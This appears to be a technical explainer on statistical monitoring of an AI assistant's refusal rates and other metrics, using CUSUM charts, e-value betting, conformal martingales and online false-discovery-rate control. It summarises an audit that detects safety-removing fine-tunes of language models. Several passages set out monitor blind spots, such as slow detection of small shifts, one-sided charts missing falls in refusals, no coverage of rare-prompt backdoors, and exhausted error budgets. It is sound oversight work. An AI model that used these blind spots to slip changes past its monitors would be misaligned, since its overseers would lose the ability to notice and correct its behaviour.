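In the billing stream, 3% of responses after the change are refusals, which add 0.4055 each, and 97% are answers, which subtract 0.01026 each. The divergence is 0.03 × 0.4055 − 0.97 × 0.01026, or about 0.0022 nats per response. If the company updates the chart after every response and sets a likelihood-ratio threshold of one million, whose logarithm is 13.8, *W* reaches the threshold after about 6,200 responses, or a little over six days.

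This first-order estimate ignores overshoot, the amount by which the last refusal usually carries *W* past the threshold. Here the overshoot is at most 0.405, which adds fewer than 200 responses to the average delay. Random variation matters far more. The standard deviation of the delay is about 2,500 responses, so an alarm after 4,000 or 9,000 responses would not be unusual.

By the same formula, raising the threshold tenfold adds only about 1,000 responses to the delay, and it makes false alarms about a tenth as frequent. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect, because halving a small shift cuts the evidence per response to roughly a quarter. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 23,000 responses to detect, even with a chart designed for it.

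A threshold of one million is far too high here. It guarantees an ARL of one million responses, or 1,000 days, which the chart with daily totals achieves with a threshold of 1,000. The guarantee counts every update as an observation, but *W* changes so little between responses that a million updates give far fewer than a million separate chances of a false alarm. The actual ARL at this threshold is about 600 million responses. Lowering the threshold to about 1,600 would give an actual ARL of about one million responses and an average delay of about 3,000.

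In the Spanish medical stream, refusals rose from 4% to 5%, and three-standard-deviation limits took nine days on average to detect the rise. A CUSUM chart with a threshold chosen this way and about the same ARL, updated after every response, would take four or five days.

### When the change is not the expected one

All these delays are calculated as if the company had guessed the new refusal rate correctly. It usually can't, and some wrong guesses lengthen the delay much more than others.

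If the company designs its chart for 3%, *W* drifts upwards only when the real rate is above 2.47%. If the rate rises to only 2.4%, the chart keeps restarting and raises an alarm only after a chance run of refusals. With the threshold of one million, this takes about 100,000 responses on average, compared with 36,000 for a chart designed for 2.4%.

Designing the chart for too small a change does less harm than the opposite mistake. If the rate jumps to 10%, a chart designed for 3% needs about 440 responses to detect it, while one designed for 10% needs about 160. The relative loss is about as large as with the opposite mistake, but the extra 280 or so responses amount to less than seven hours of traffic. The chart should therefore be designed for the smallest change worth an alarm.

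A chart designed to detect a rise in refusals cannot detect a fall, because *W* stays close to zero. On medical questions a fall could easily be the more dangerous change, since the assistant may have started to answer questions that it should refuse. The usual solution is a two-sided chart, which runs one CUSUM for a rise and another for a fall and raises an alarm when either reaches its threshold. Two charts produce about twice as many false alarms as one. Doubling both thresholds offsets this increase and delays detection of the rise to 3% by only about 300 responses.

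To cover several possible sizes of shift, the company could run four CUSUMs, designed for rises to 2.4%, 3%, 5% and 10%. Shin and colleagues show that it can average their likelihood-ratio statistics and keep the same threshold without losing the ARL guarantee. At worst, the best-suited chart has to reach four times the threshold by itself. That adds about 630 responses to the delay for the rise to 3%, while the delay for the rise to 2.4% drops from about 100,000 responses to at most 40,000 or so.

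The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart estimates the size of the shift from the data for every possible starting time. But in most cases it has no simple recursion, so the memory and computing time it needs keep growing unless the operator restricts it to a recent window.

Running several charts at once does not protect against a wrong baseline, because CUSUM relies on the sum drifting downward when nothing has changed. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies CUSUM to radio signals, points out that with no drift, the sum can wander over the threshold without any change. If the billing stream's normal refusal rate is actually 2.5% instead of 2%, *W* drifts slightly upward from the start. The chart with the threshold of one million then produces a false alarm after about 35,000 responses on average, instead of 600 million.

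### Learning the likelihood ratio from data

A refusal rate has a simple likelihood ratio because each response has only two possible outcomes. The ratio may be impossible to write down for a stream that combines many measurements, but a classifier can estimate it. If an engineer trains the classifier to distinguish equal amounts of data from before and after a change, the logarithm of its predicted odds approximates the log-likelihood ratio. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (2022) used this connection to build a detector for complex, high-dimensional data.

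*DeepLLR-CUSUM* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to monitoring computer systems. The method trains a small neural network on examples from before and after a change, rescales the network's scores using the pre-change data, and feeds them into the ordinary CUSUM recursion. To find the threshold that gives the intended ARL, it repeatedly resamples the pre-change data in blocks, which preserves the dependence between neighboring values.

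*DeepLLR-CUSUM* tests the method on hourly network traffic from the Czech operator CESNET and on synthetic data. The planted changes affected the shape of the distribution or the dependence between values, but not simpler properties such as the average. The paper reports an average delay of 1.2 to 1.3 samples, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a CUSUM that assumes normally distributed data and 28 to 55 for one that uses the forecast errors of a recurrent neural network. All three had the same target ARL.

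This is good evidence against relying on forecast errors to detect such changes. The case for choosing the learned ratio over the simpler CUSUM is weak, because both detected the planted changes almost immediately. The test therefore couldn't show much about small shifts, where most of the detection delay occurs.

The network also needs examples from after the change, which a company rarely has for a problem it hasn't seen yet. If the real problem looks different from the examples, the learned score is no longer the right likelihood ratio. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives a formula in which the detection delay is inversely proportional to the information the score captures, so a score that captures half of the available information per observation takes about twice as long to raise the alarm.

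## Evidence that can be checked at any time

The ARL guarantee for CUSUM assumes that the operator knows how a stream behaves before a change. Often the operator knows less, perhaps only that the refusal rate has been at most 2%. The operator also wants to check the evidence at any time and act as soon as it seems strong.

An ordinary p-value isn't reliable when it is checked repeatedly as data arrive, as McPherson showed for clinical trials. It moves up and down, so someone who stops when it is low reports one of its lowest values instead of a typical one. With standard tests, anyone who keeps checking long enough will always get a p-value below 0.05.

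Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that statisticians have complained since the 1940s, without much effect, about researchers checking whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to doing this. Ramdas and colleagues argue that researchers need tools that allow such checks, and they describe tools that treat a statistical test as a series of bets.

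### A bet on the refusal rate

Suppose the company wants to test the null hypothesis that its assistant refuses at most 2% of billing questions, and a gambler can buy a $1 ticket before each response. The ticket pays $1.50 if the assistant refuses and about 99 cents if it answers. At a refusal rate of exactly 2%, the average payout is 0.02 × 1.50 + 0.98 × 0.9898, or $1. At any lower rate it is less than $1, so the gambler can expect a profit only if the null hypothesis is false.

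The payout of such a ticket is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

These payouts are the same likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. Fair tickets also exist for data with an unknown distribution. If a classifier scores toxicity from 0 to 1, a ticket could pay 1 + 0.51 × (score − 0.02). Its expected payout is at most $1 if the average score is no higher than 0.02, however the scores are distributed. The refusal ticket is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

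If a gambler starts with $1 and bets everything each time, their wealth is the product of the payouts per dollar so far. A normal day with 20 refusals in 1,000 responses turns $1 into 14 cents. A day with 30 refusals turns $1 into $9.16, and a second such day turns that into $84.

This wealth is an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most one whenever the gambler stops, even if the gambler picks the moment by watching the data. Ville's inequality follows from this property. It states that under the null hypothesis, an e-process has at most a probability *α* of *ever* reaching 1/*α*. For *α* = 5%, the threshold is $20, and the proof is short:

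1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20 and otherwise plays forever.
2. This rule is a stopping time, so the gambler's expected final wealth is at most $1.
3. If the chance of reaching $20 is *p*, the expected final wealth is at least 20*p*. Therefore *p* is at most 1/20.

The number of looks doesn't appear in this argument, so the company can check the wealth after every response at no extra risk.

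However, a single look needs stronger evidence than it would in a test planned for that day alone. A day with 29 refusals has a p-value of about 0.03, which would count as significant in such a test, but it turns $1 into only $6. Reaching $20 in one day takes 32 refusals.

### Restarting the bet

A bet that starts at deployment, like a plain running sum, is poor at detecting later changes because the gambler loses money on normal days and has to win it back. The third column of this table shows the gambler's wealth on seven of the ten invented days from the CUSUM example, where the refusal rate rises from 2% to 3% on day 6.

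| Day | Refusals in 1,000 responses | One bet, started on day 1 | Total of bets started every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| 3 | 27 | $0.08 | $3.58 |
| 5 | 21 | $0.0007 | $0.26 |
| 7 | 26 | $0.008 | $15 |
| 8 | 33 | $0.25 | $509 |
| 9 | 28 | $0.98 | $2,034 |
| 10 | 31 | $13.64 | $28,255 |

By day 5, the single bet is worth less than a tenth of a cent. Five days at the higher refusal rate raise it to $13.64, which is still less than $20.

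Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet at every observation. The last column of the table shows the combined value of all the bets when the gambler starts each morning's bet with a new dollar. A bet that starts on day 6 doesn't carry the losses from earlier normal days, so those losses hardly affect the total.

This total is an e-detector. Formally, an e-detector is a nonnegative process *M* that satisfies the following condition for every stopping time *τ* when nothing has changed:

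expected value of *M* at time *τ* ≤ expected value of *τ*

In betting terms, the gambler's expected wealth can't exceed the expected number of dollars paid in. The monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/*α*, so its ARL is at least 1/*α*, by the same argument as for the Shiryaev–Roberts chart.

With likelihood-ratio tickets, the total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so the table's e-detector passes a threshold of 1,000 on day 9, as the Shiryaev–Roberts chart did. Using the value of the best single ticket instead of the total gives CUSUM. E-detectors extend both methods by allowing any fair ticket. The data before the change don't have to be independent or follow one fixed distribution, as long as each ticket's expected payout, given everything seen so far, is at most $1.

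Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results were too irregular for a standard model. They assumed only that the team's average margin was at most −1 point before the change and that no margin exceeded 80 points. They wanted to detect a rise in the average to above +1, with an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. The e-detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

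An e-detector also protects against early false alarms, which an ARL guarantee alone doesn't do. For example, a rule could ignore the data and flip a coin, raising an alarm on day 1 for heads and on day 1,999 for tails. Its ARL would be 1,000 days, yet half of all unchanged streams would trigger a false alarm on the first day.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that an e-detector with a threshold of *b* raises a false alarm by time *t* with probability at most *t*/*b*. For a threshold of 1,000 days, that is at most 3% in the first month and 36.5% in the first year. The paper also proves a broader version in which the data may determine when the monitoring period ends. Every alarm rule with this broader guarantee is equivalent to putting a threshold on some e-detector, which the paper also proves.

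*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) also shows how weak the ARL is without such a bound. It constructs a case in which no bet can make wealth grow exponentially after the change, yet for any required ARL, some rule meets it with a worst-case delay of at most two observations. Such a rule can do this only by raising too many false alarms early on.

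### What a lifetime guarantee costs

Even a good e-detector will eventually raise a false alarm. An operator who finds this unacceptable can limit the PFA, the chance that an unchanged stream *ever* triggers one. Shin and colleagues explain how to convert an e-detector for this purpose. Each new bet gets a stake of less than $1, and the stakes add up to at most $1 however long monitoring continues. The combined value of the bets is then an e-process, so Ville's inequality limits the PFA.

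Later bets must start with smaller stakes, so they have to grow by a larger factor to reach $20. Suppose the bet that starts on day *k* gets 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) dollars. A bet that starts after 1,000 days then gets about a millionth of a dollar and must grow about 20-million-fold. The next table shows the estimated delays for the billing stream, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the required growth factor by the average evidence per day. These estimates assume that the company designs the bet for the change that occurs.

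| Change begins after | Rise to 3%, ARL of 1,000 days | Rise to 3%, PFA of 5% | Rise to 2.5%, ARL of 1,000 days | Rise to 2.5%, PFA of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.1 days | 4.5 days | 12 days | 17 days |
| 1,000 days | 3.1 days | 7.6 days | 12 days | 28 days |
| 10 years | 3.1 days | 8.8 days | 12 days | 33 days |

The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it increases slowly but has no upper limit. In return, the company gets far fewer false alarms. With 1,000 unchanged streams, a PFA of 5% allows an average of at most 50 false alarms in total, however long the monitoring lasts, while an ARL of 1,000 days allows about one a day. Like the FWER, the PFA makes most sense for alarms that do damage when false, such as alarms that automatically roll back a model.

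In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) show that the average delay under a PFA limit can even be infinite. They study monitors that don't know the baseline in advance, so any steady refusal rate might be normal. With a PFA of 5%, a stream that has always had a 3% refusal rate must have at least a 95% chance of never triggering an alarm. A stream that rises from 2% to 3% after 30 days may, by chance, have looked like a 3% stream from the start. So there is always some chance that the alarm never comes, which makes the average delay infinite. Saha and Ramdas instead prove that the delay is short with high probability, apart from the same logarithmic increase for late changes.

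A monitor that averages over its whole history is much slower to detect late changes. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a software guide to tracking AI metrics, describes an alarm that goes off when the evidence shows that the average error rate since deployment is above a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the error rate is 4% for 100 weeks before jumping to 8%. Even with perfect measurements, the average since deployment won't pass 5% for another 33 weeks. The guide suggests averaging over only the most recent batches to make the monitor more sensitive.

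### Testing whether a language model's behavior has shifted

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to compare two versions of a model. A developer might use the test to check whether fine-tuning had side effects, and a regulator to check that a model behind an API still behaves like the version the regulator certified. The test sends the same prompts to both versions and scores each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

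The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most *ε*, a tolerance the user chooses. The test measures this distance with a small neural network *φ* that assigns each score a number between −½ and ½. The distance is the largest difference between the two versions' averages of *φ* that any such network can produce.

For each prompt, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the betting score:

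(1 + *φ*(baseline version's score) − *φ*(current version's score)) / exp(*ε*)

The network trains only on earlier batches, so the gambler places each bet before seeing the result. If the true distance is at most *ε*, the expected value of the top line is at most 1 + *ε*, which is never more than exp(*ε*), so the bet is fair. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/*α*, or 20 in these experiments.

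Richter and colleagues first tested for any change, with *ε* = 0. They took instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B and removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each model and compared each one's toxicity with the original's. The test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original, using at most 2,000 prompts per run. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more.

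Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds, gave a false positive rate below 5% for all three models with up to 4,000 prompts. This comparison was run only 24 times per model, so a rate below 5% means at most one false positive for each. The proof is a better reason to trust the 5% limit than the experiment is. The limit applies to each audit separately, so a developer who audits 100 harmless updates could still get about five false positives.

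### Ignoring changes too small to matter

With *ε* = 0, the test will eventually detect any difference that its network can learn, however trivial. A positive tolerance *ε* removes a share of the gambler's wealth at every bet. At *ε* = 0.0038, one of the values that Richter and colleagues used, these reductions divide the wealth by about four million over 4,000 prompts. Only a change larger than the tolerance can reliably produce enough winnings to outweigh them.

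For a yes-or-no score such as refusal, the distance can't exceed the difference between the two refusal rates. A tolerance of 0.005 therefore covers any change of up to half a percentage point. For other scores, *ε* is harder to interpret, so Richter and colleagues set it by measuring a change they considered acceptable.

The value of 0.0038 was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity. With low tolerances, the test detected all five models in every run. As the tolerance *ε* rose towards a model's estimated distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as it should. For one model, the test raised three false positives in 24 runs at two of the tolerances. That is above 5%, but a test with a true false positive rate of 5% would still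 produce at least three in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

One translation experiment used an *ε* of 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3's results with simple prompts and with prompts that included examples. The test detected a difference between Llama 3 and Aya-23-8B in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. Aya-23-8B is a much better translator, so an alarm from this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has got worse.

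Measuring an acceptable distance is difficult. In a case study on toxicity, the estimated distances for two of the altered checkpoints kept rising as the researchers used more data, up to the entire dataset, so the right *ε* depends partly on how much data the network gets. The test also needs a reliable scoring function, and it isn't designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behavior only on rare prompts.

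### Monitoring without a known baseline

Richter and colleagues can compare a model with its earlier version, but many operators have only a single stream and no exact baseline. Saha and Ramdas handle this by running an e-detector for every possible baseline and raising an alarm only when all of them have reached the threshold. A conformal test martingale avoids listing the baselines. It tests whether the data are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain how it works:

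1. Give each observation a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the true value.
2. Calculate the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, breaking ties at random. This is the conformal p-value.
3. Bet on the next p-value. One possible ticket pays 1.5 minus the p-value, so it makes money when new observations are unusually strange.

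If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The ticket's average payout is then exactly $1, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm.

But harmless changes also violate exchangeability. A hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might start to admit more young adults, whose risk is easy to predict. An ordinary conformal martingale could then raise an alarm even though the predictions were as good as before.

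WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' method, adapts to such changes. It runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, a classifier estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and WATCH uses these estimates to reweight the old scores. From then on, WATCH tests whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes is still the same and whether the estimated weights are right. An alarm from both martingales suggests that the inputs have changed too much to adapt to. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relationship has changed, as it would if a new infection were especially severe in children.

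On medical survey data with a harmless shift in the inputs, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms but WATCH didn't. With a PFA limit of 1%, WATCH detected harmful changes on three datasets with average delays of 116 to 190 observations. An earlier method that tracks the prediction intervals' error rate directly took more than three times as long. The ordinary martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection. Replacing the PFA limit with an ARL of 20,000 observations cut WATCH's delays by 12% to 18%.

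The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that the general theorem needs, which is that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues corrected this in the fifth version and gave a counterexample to the original theorem. They note that the assumption holds under the null hypothesis that WATCH tests, so the experiments remain valid.

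*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which uses conformal p-values to monitor calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and what actually happens. PITMonitor records where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution. If the model gave a 90% probability that a delivery would take less time than it did, the value is 0.9. PITMonitor tests whether the distribution of these values changes, so a model whose calibration improves can trigger an alarm, but one that is always overconfident by the same amount doesn't. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the values are independent and identically distributed until the change.

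Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. With a PFA limit of 5%, it raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space and spread.

ADWIN, an older detector that compares recent data with earlier data in a window of varying length, did better in every scenario. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and had delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. But that false alarm rate was measured over just 2,500 unchanged observations per stream, and ADWIN has no guarantee on false alarms over a whole stream. An operator monitoring for years can't assume the rate will stay that low.

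PITMonitor is less sensitive to changes that come late in a long stream. It uses the shrinking stakes described above, so detecting a late change takes stronger evidence. It also learns how to bet from all the past p-values, so it adapts slowly to a change after a long stable period. As the new observations join the reference data, they gradually stop looking unusual. If the evidence fades before the wealth reaches the threshold, PITMonitor may never detect the change. Farran suggests resetting the betting strategy periodically, but the simulations don't include resets or stable periods longer than 2,500 observations.

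## Online multiple-testing control for a continuing series of checks

The monitors described so far limit false alarms on one stream at a time. A company with 1,000 streams also needs to limit the errors in its whole, growing list of reported changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure isn't designed for this, because it needs all the p-values at once and more arrive every day.

Rerunning the procedure each day on every p-value so far can keep changing past decisions, as Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*. Suppose ten tests on Monday produce one small p-value, 0.004. At a level of 5%, its limit is 0.05/10, or 0.005, so the company reports a change. If ten more tests on Tuesday find nothing, the limit drops to 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the company has to withdraw Monday's report, though an engineer may already have rolled back the model.

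Online multiple testing makes each decision immediately and never revises it. The significance level for each test can depend only on earlier results. In monitoring, a natural hypothesis is that one stream matched its baseline during one time window, for example that the refusal rate on Spanish-language medical questions was normal on Monday. With daily windows, the company tests 1,000 hypotheses a day. Statisticians call a rejected hypothesis a discovery, which here is an alarm about one stream in one window.

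This definition counts windows rather than changes, so a bug that raises the refusal rate for ten days can produce ten correct discoveries. If one broken stream produces 95 discoveries and healthy streams produce five, only 5% of the discoveries are false, but an engineer would find one real problem and five false alarms.

### Alpha-investing

The simplest online method is alpha-spending, which extends the Bonferroni correction to an unlimited number of tests. The company sets the significance levels of all future tests so that they add up to at most 0.05. This controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), but the levels have to shrink towards zero, which makes later tests less likely to detect a change.

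Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed a less strict method, alpha-investing, in 2008. The monitor starts with a budget called alpha-wealth. Each test uses up part of the budget and each discovery restores some, so testing can continue at useful significance levels as long as there are new discoveries.

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, explain why discoveries can pay for more tests. On an unchanged stream, the chance of a false alarm is at most the test's level, so the expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the levels. This gives a cautious estimate of the false share:

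estimated false share = sum of levels so far / number of discoveries so far

The monitor has to keep this estimate at or below 5%. Each discovery after the first adds one to the denominator, which lets the sum of the levels rise by another 0.05. The first discovery doesn't change the denominator, because it is already one when there are no discoveries. This rule controls the FDR if the p-values are independent and extra discoveries never lower later levels.

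Foster and Stine's original method controls only the marginal FDR, which is roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. This can differ greatly from the FDR, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. Suppose that in nine months out of ten a monitor raises one alarm, which is false, and in the tenth it raises 91, all correct. The marginal FDR is 9/100, or 9%, but the FDR, averaged over months, is 90%.

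### LOND

Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, introduced two methods that control the FDR itself. One is LOND, short for "levels based on number of discoveries". It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, choose a target *α* and a sequence of nonnegative numbers *γ*(1), *γ*(2), and so on that add up to at most one.
2. At test *t*, count the discoveries so far, *D*.
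3. Set the level to *αγ*(*t*)(*D* + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at or below this level, and add one to *D*.

The proof bounds how much each test can add to the expected share of false alarms in the list. A false alarm at test *t* can never make up more than 1/(*D* + 1) of the list, because the list already has *D* discoveries and never shrinks. If the p-values are independent, the chance of that false alarm is at most *αγ*(*t*)(*D* + 1). Test *t* therefore adds at most *αγ*(*t*), and these bounds add up to at most *α* over all tests.

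Suppose the company chooses *α* = 0.05 and *γ*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)). If there are no discoveries, the level is 0.025 for the first test, 0.00045 for the tenth, 0.000005 for the hundredth and about 0.00000005 for the thousandth.

The company reaches that point on its first day. By the same normal approximation, the Spanish medical stream would then need 74 refusals in a day to trigger an alarm, compared with 66 under a daily Bonferroni correction. If its refusal rate rose from 4% to 5%, a day with that many refusals would come only once in several years, and the level would keep falling in the meantime. Even nine earlier discoveries would raise the level only tenfold.

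The order of the tests also matters, because on the first day the level for the first stream is about 500,000 times the level for the last. Javanmard and Montanari note that testing the most likely changes first increases power, so the company should start with the streams that a recent update is most likely to have affected.

### LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS

Javanmard and Montanari's other method, LORD ("levels based on recent discovery"), restarts the sequence of levels after each discovery. If the first discovery comes at test 1,000, LOND only doubles the next level, to 1 in 10 million, while LORD returns it to 0.025.

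LORD++, the improved version by Ramdas and colleagues, starts a new sequence at each discovery and adds up all the sequences:

level = *W*₀*γ*(*t*) + (*α* − *W*₀)*γ*(tests since the first discovery) + *α* × sum of *γ*(tests since each later discovery)

Here *W*₀ is the initial budget, usually half of *α*. The FDR guarantee assumes independent p-values, although a later proof extends it to some forms of positive dependence.

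LORD++ counts the full level of every test against the error budget, even for streams that have changed and so can't produce a false alarm. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and Wainwright, 2018) reduces this waste by estimating how much of the budget goes to unchanged streams. It counts only tests with p-values above a cutoff, usually 0.5, and at that cutoff it counts twice the level for each. About half of the p-values from unchanged streams are above 0.5, so the doubling is right on average. Changed streams mostly have small p-values, so most of their tests use none of the budget.

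This goes wrong when many p-values are close to one. If the company tests only for rises in refusals, for example, any stream whose refusal rate has fallen produces such p-values, and SAFFRON charges double the level for almost all of them. *ADDIS* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) solves this by discarding large p-values. With the usual settings, it ignores those above 0.5 and charges four times the level for those between 0.25 and 0.5.

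The table shows the average charge for 1,000 tests, each at a level of 0.0001.

| Streams tested | LORD++ | SAFFRON | ADDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unchanged | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 800 unchanged, 200 with p-values near zero | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 400 unchanged, 600 with p-values near one | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

SAFFRON and ADDIS rely on independence, as LORD++ does. A healthy production system is usually close to the first row, where neither saves anything. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, report that SAFFRON and ADDIS typically improve on LORD only when more than half of the hypotheses are false. The third row gives the company a better reason to choose ADDIS, since one-sided tests can easily produce many p-values near one.

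### When the budget runs dry

In anomaly detection, real anomalies typically make up less than 1% of the tests. Rebjock and colleagues simulated streams of 20,000 tests and found that as anomalies became rarer, the power of all three methods fell to almost zero. Their precision still looked excellent only because they had stopped reporting anything. They had exhausted their error budget, which statisticians call "alpha-death".

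No choice of *γ* can keep the test levels from approaching zero if no discoveries are made. Because the FDR equals the FWER when nothing has changed, an FDR limit of 5% that holds forever implies a PFA of at most 5% for the company's whole system. With independent tests, this is possible only if the levels before the first discovery have a finite sum, so they must approach zero. A sequence that falls more slowly only delays this. After a year of 1,000 tests a day without a discovery, LORD++ with its usual sequence has a level of about 2 in a billion, compared with about 4 in 10 trillion for the LOND example.

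Too many discoveries cause the opposite problem. Suppose an outage produces 200 correct discoveries, which add about 10 (200 × 0.05) to the total significance level available for later tests. If the monitor then raises ten false alarms in a row, the false share of the whole list is 10/210, still below 5%, but an engineer who joined after the outage would have seen only false alarms.

Ramdas and colleagues call this "piggybacking". They simulated 1,000 tests in which most of the null hypotheses were false, followed by 1,000 in which most were true. After the switch, the share of LORD++'s recent discoveries that were false rose sharply.

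Their remedy, the decaying-memory FDR, multiplies the weight of every earlier discovery by a factor *δ* with each new test, both in the count of false discoveries and in the count of all discoveries. A version of LORD++ with *δ* = 0.99 smoothed out most of the spike with little loss of power. At that setting, a discovery loses half its weight after 69 tests, or less than two hours if the company spreads its 1,000 daily tests evenly. A half-life of one week would require a *δ* of about 0.9999.

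Forgetting old discoveries doesn't refill an empty budget, so Ramdas and colleagues suggest pausing the tests until the old discoveries have faded. Rebjock and colleagues object that the monitor would miss even the most extreme changes during the pause, and that nobody has proved the FDR is still under control after the restart.

Their alternative sets a minimum level of *αη*(1 − *δ*), where *η* is a constant they add to the number of discoveries in the denominator. With *α* = 0.05, *η* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9999, the minimum is 0.000005. If none of its 1,000 streams changed, the company would get about one false alarm every 200 days. With *δ* = 0.99, it would get one every two days.

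During quiet periods, this method works much like an ordinary fixed threshold. In simulations by Rebjock and colleagues, the two had a similar trade-off between precision and the share of anomalies detected, but their method lets an operator choose the target precision in advance, without labeled data. This advantage depends on good p-values. On real server data, with p-values from a simple forecast, the method didn't control the ordinary FDR very precisely, though it came much closer to the target for the decaying-memory FDR.

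### Overlapping windows

The guarantees so far mostly assume independent tests. But suppose the company tests the refusal rate over the past seven days every day. Consecutive windows share six days of data, so one chance cluster of refusals can cause several false alarms in a row. LORD makes this worse because each false alarm raises the significance level for the next tests, whose p-values are low because of the same cluster.

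*Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) lists other sources of dependence, such as holidays that affect many tests at once and the use of the same data for several tests. The company reuses data in this way whenever it computes 40 metrics from the same conversations.

Dividing LOND's level at test *t* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t* controls the FDR under any dependence, but it makes an already tiny level 7.5 times smaller at the thousandth test. If the dependence lasts only a limited time, Rebjock and colleagues have a milder remedy, which delays the reward for each discovery until the data no longer overlap. With the company's seven-day windows, that would take about 7,000 tests. Their proof covers only a version of the marginal FDR.

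Xu and Ramdas's method, e-LOND, avoids the extra division by using e-values. It sets the same levels as LOND but raises an alarm when the e-value is at least one divided by the level. The proof shows why dependence no longer matters:

1. As before, a false alarm at test *t* makes up at most 1/(*D* + 1) of the list.
2. The alarm requires an e-value of at least 1/(*αγ*(*t*)(*D* + 1)). Rearranging this shows that 1/(*D* + 1) is at most *αγ*(*t*) times the e-value.
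3. The number of earlier discoveries has dropped out. An unchanged stream's e-value is at most one on average, so test *t* adds at most *αγ*(*t*) to the expected false share, however the tests depend on one another.

The e-value can come from an e-process that the operator stops at any time, so the windows don't need a fixed length. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) adapts a version of e-LOND to experiments that keep adding new treatments.

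But e-LOND's test levels still shrink, as LOND's do. At the thousandth test without a discovery, an alarm requires an e-value of about 20 million. With the bet on a rise from 2% to 3% in the billing stream, reaching that value would take 66 refusals in a day, when 20 are normal.

*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) presents a "donation" method that reduces the waste and keeps the guarantee. When an earlier e-value was larger than its alarm required, the method can transfer some of the excess to the current test. It can also use up to one unit of each e-value that didn't trigger an alarm. In a test on counts of New York taxi passengers, which include several periods of unusual demand, donation e-LOND made 16 detections inside these periods, compared with eight for ordinary e-LOND.

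A second improvement, closed e-LOND, made ten. It can detect more than donation when many hypotheses are false, but its running time grew to about an hour for 3,000 tests, while donation took milliseconds. The company would reach 3,000 tests in three days.

### e-LORD and e-SAFFRON

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, try to get more power by adjusting the levels to the results so far. Their main method, e-LORD, uses this rule:

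level = *ω* × remaining budget × (*D* + 1)

The fraction *ω* falls slightly after a discovery and rises slightly after a test without one. A discovery increases the multiplier *D* + 1 but, unlike in alpha-investing, never adds to the budget. A second method, e-SAFFRON, doesn't deduct from the budget for tests with large e-values, which probably come from streams that have changed.

The FDR guarantee for both methods requires that an unchanged stream's e-value be at most one on average, given all earlier decisions. This is weaker than independence, but overlapping windows generally violate it. If yesterday's seven-day window triggered a false alarm, today's e-value will probably be high too, because the two windows share six days. Two metrics computed from the same conversations can have the same problem. In these cases the company would need e-LOND, or e-values that measure only the new evidence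 in each test.

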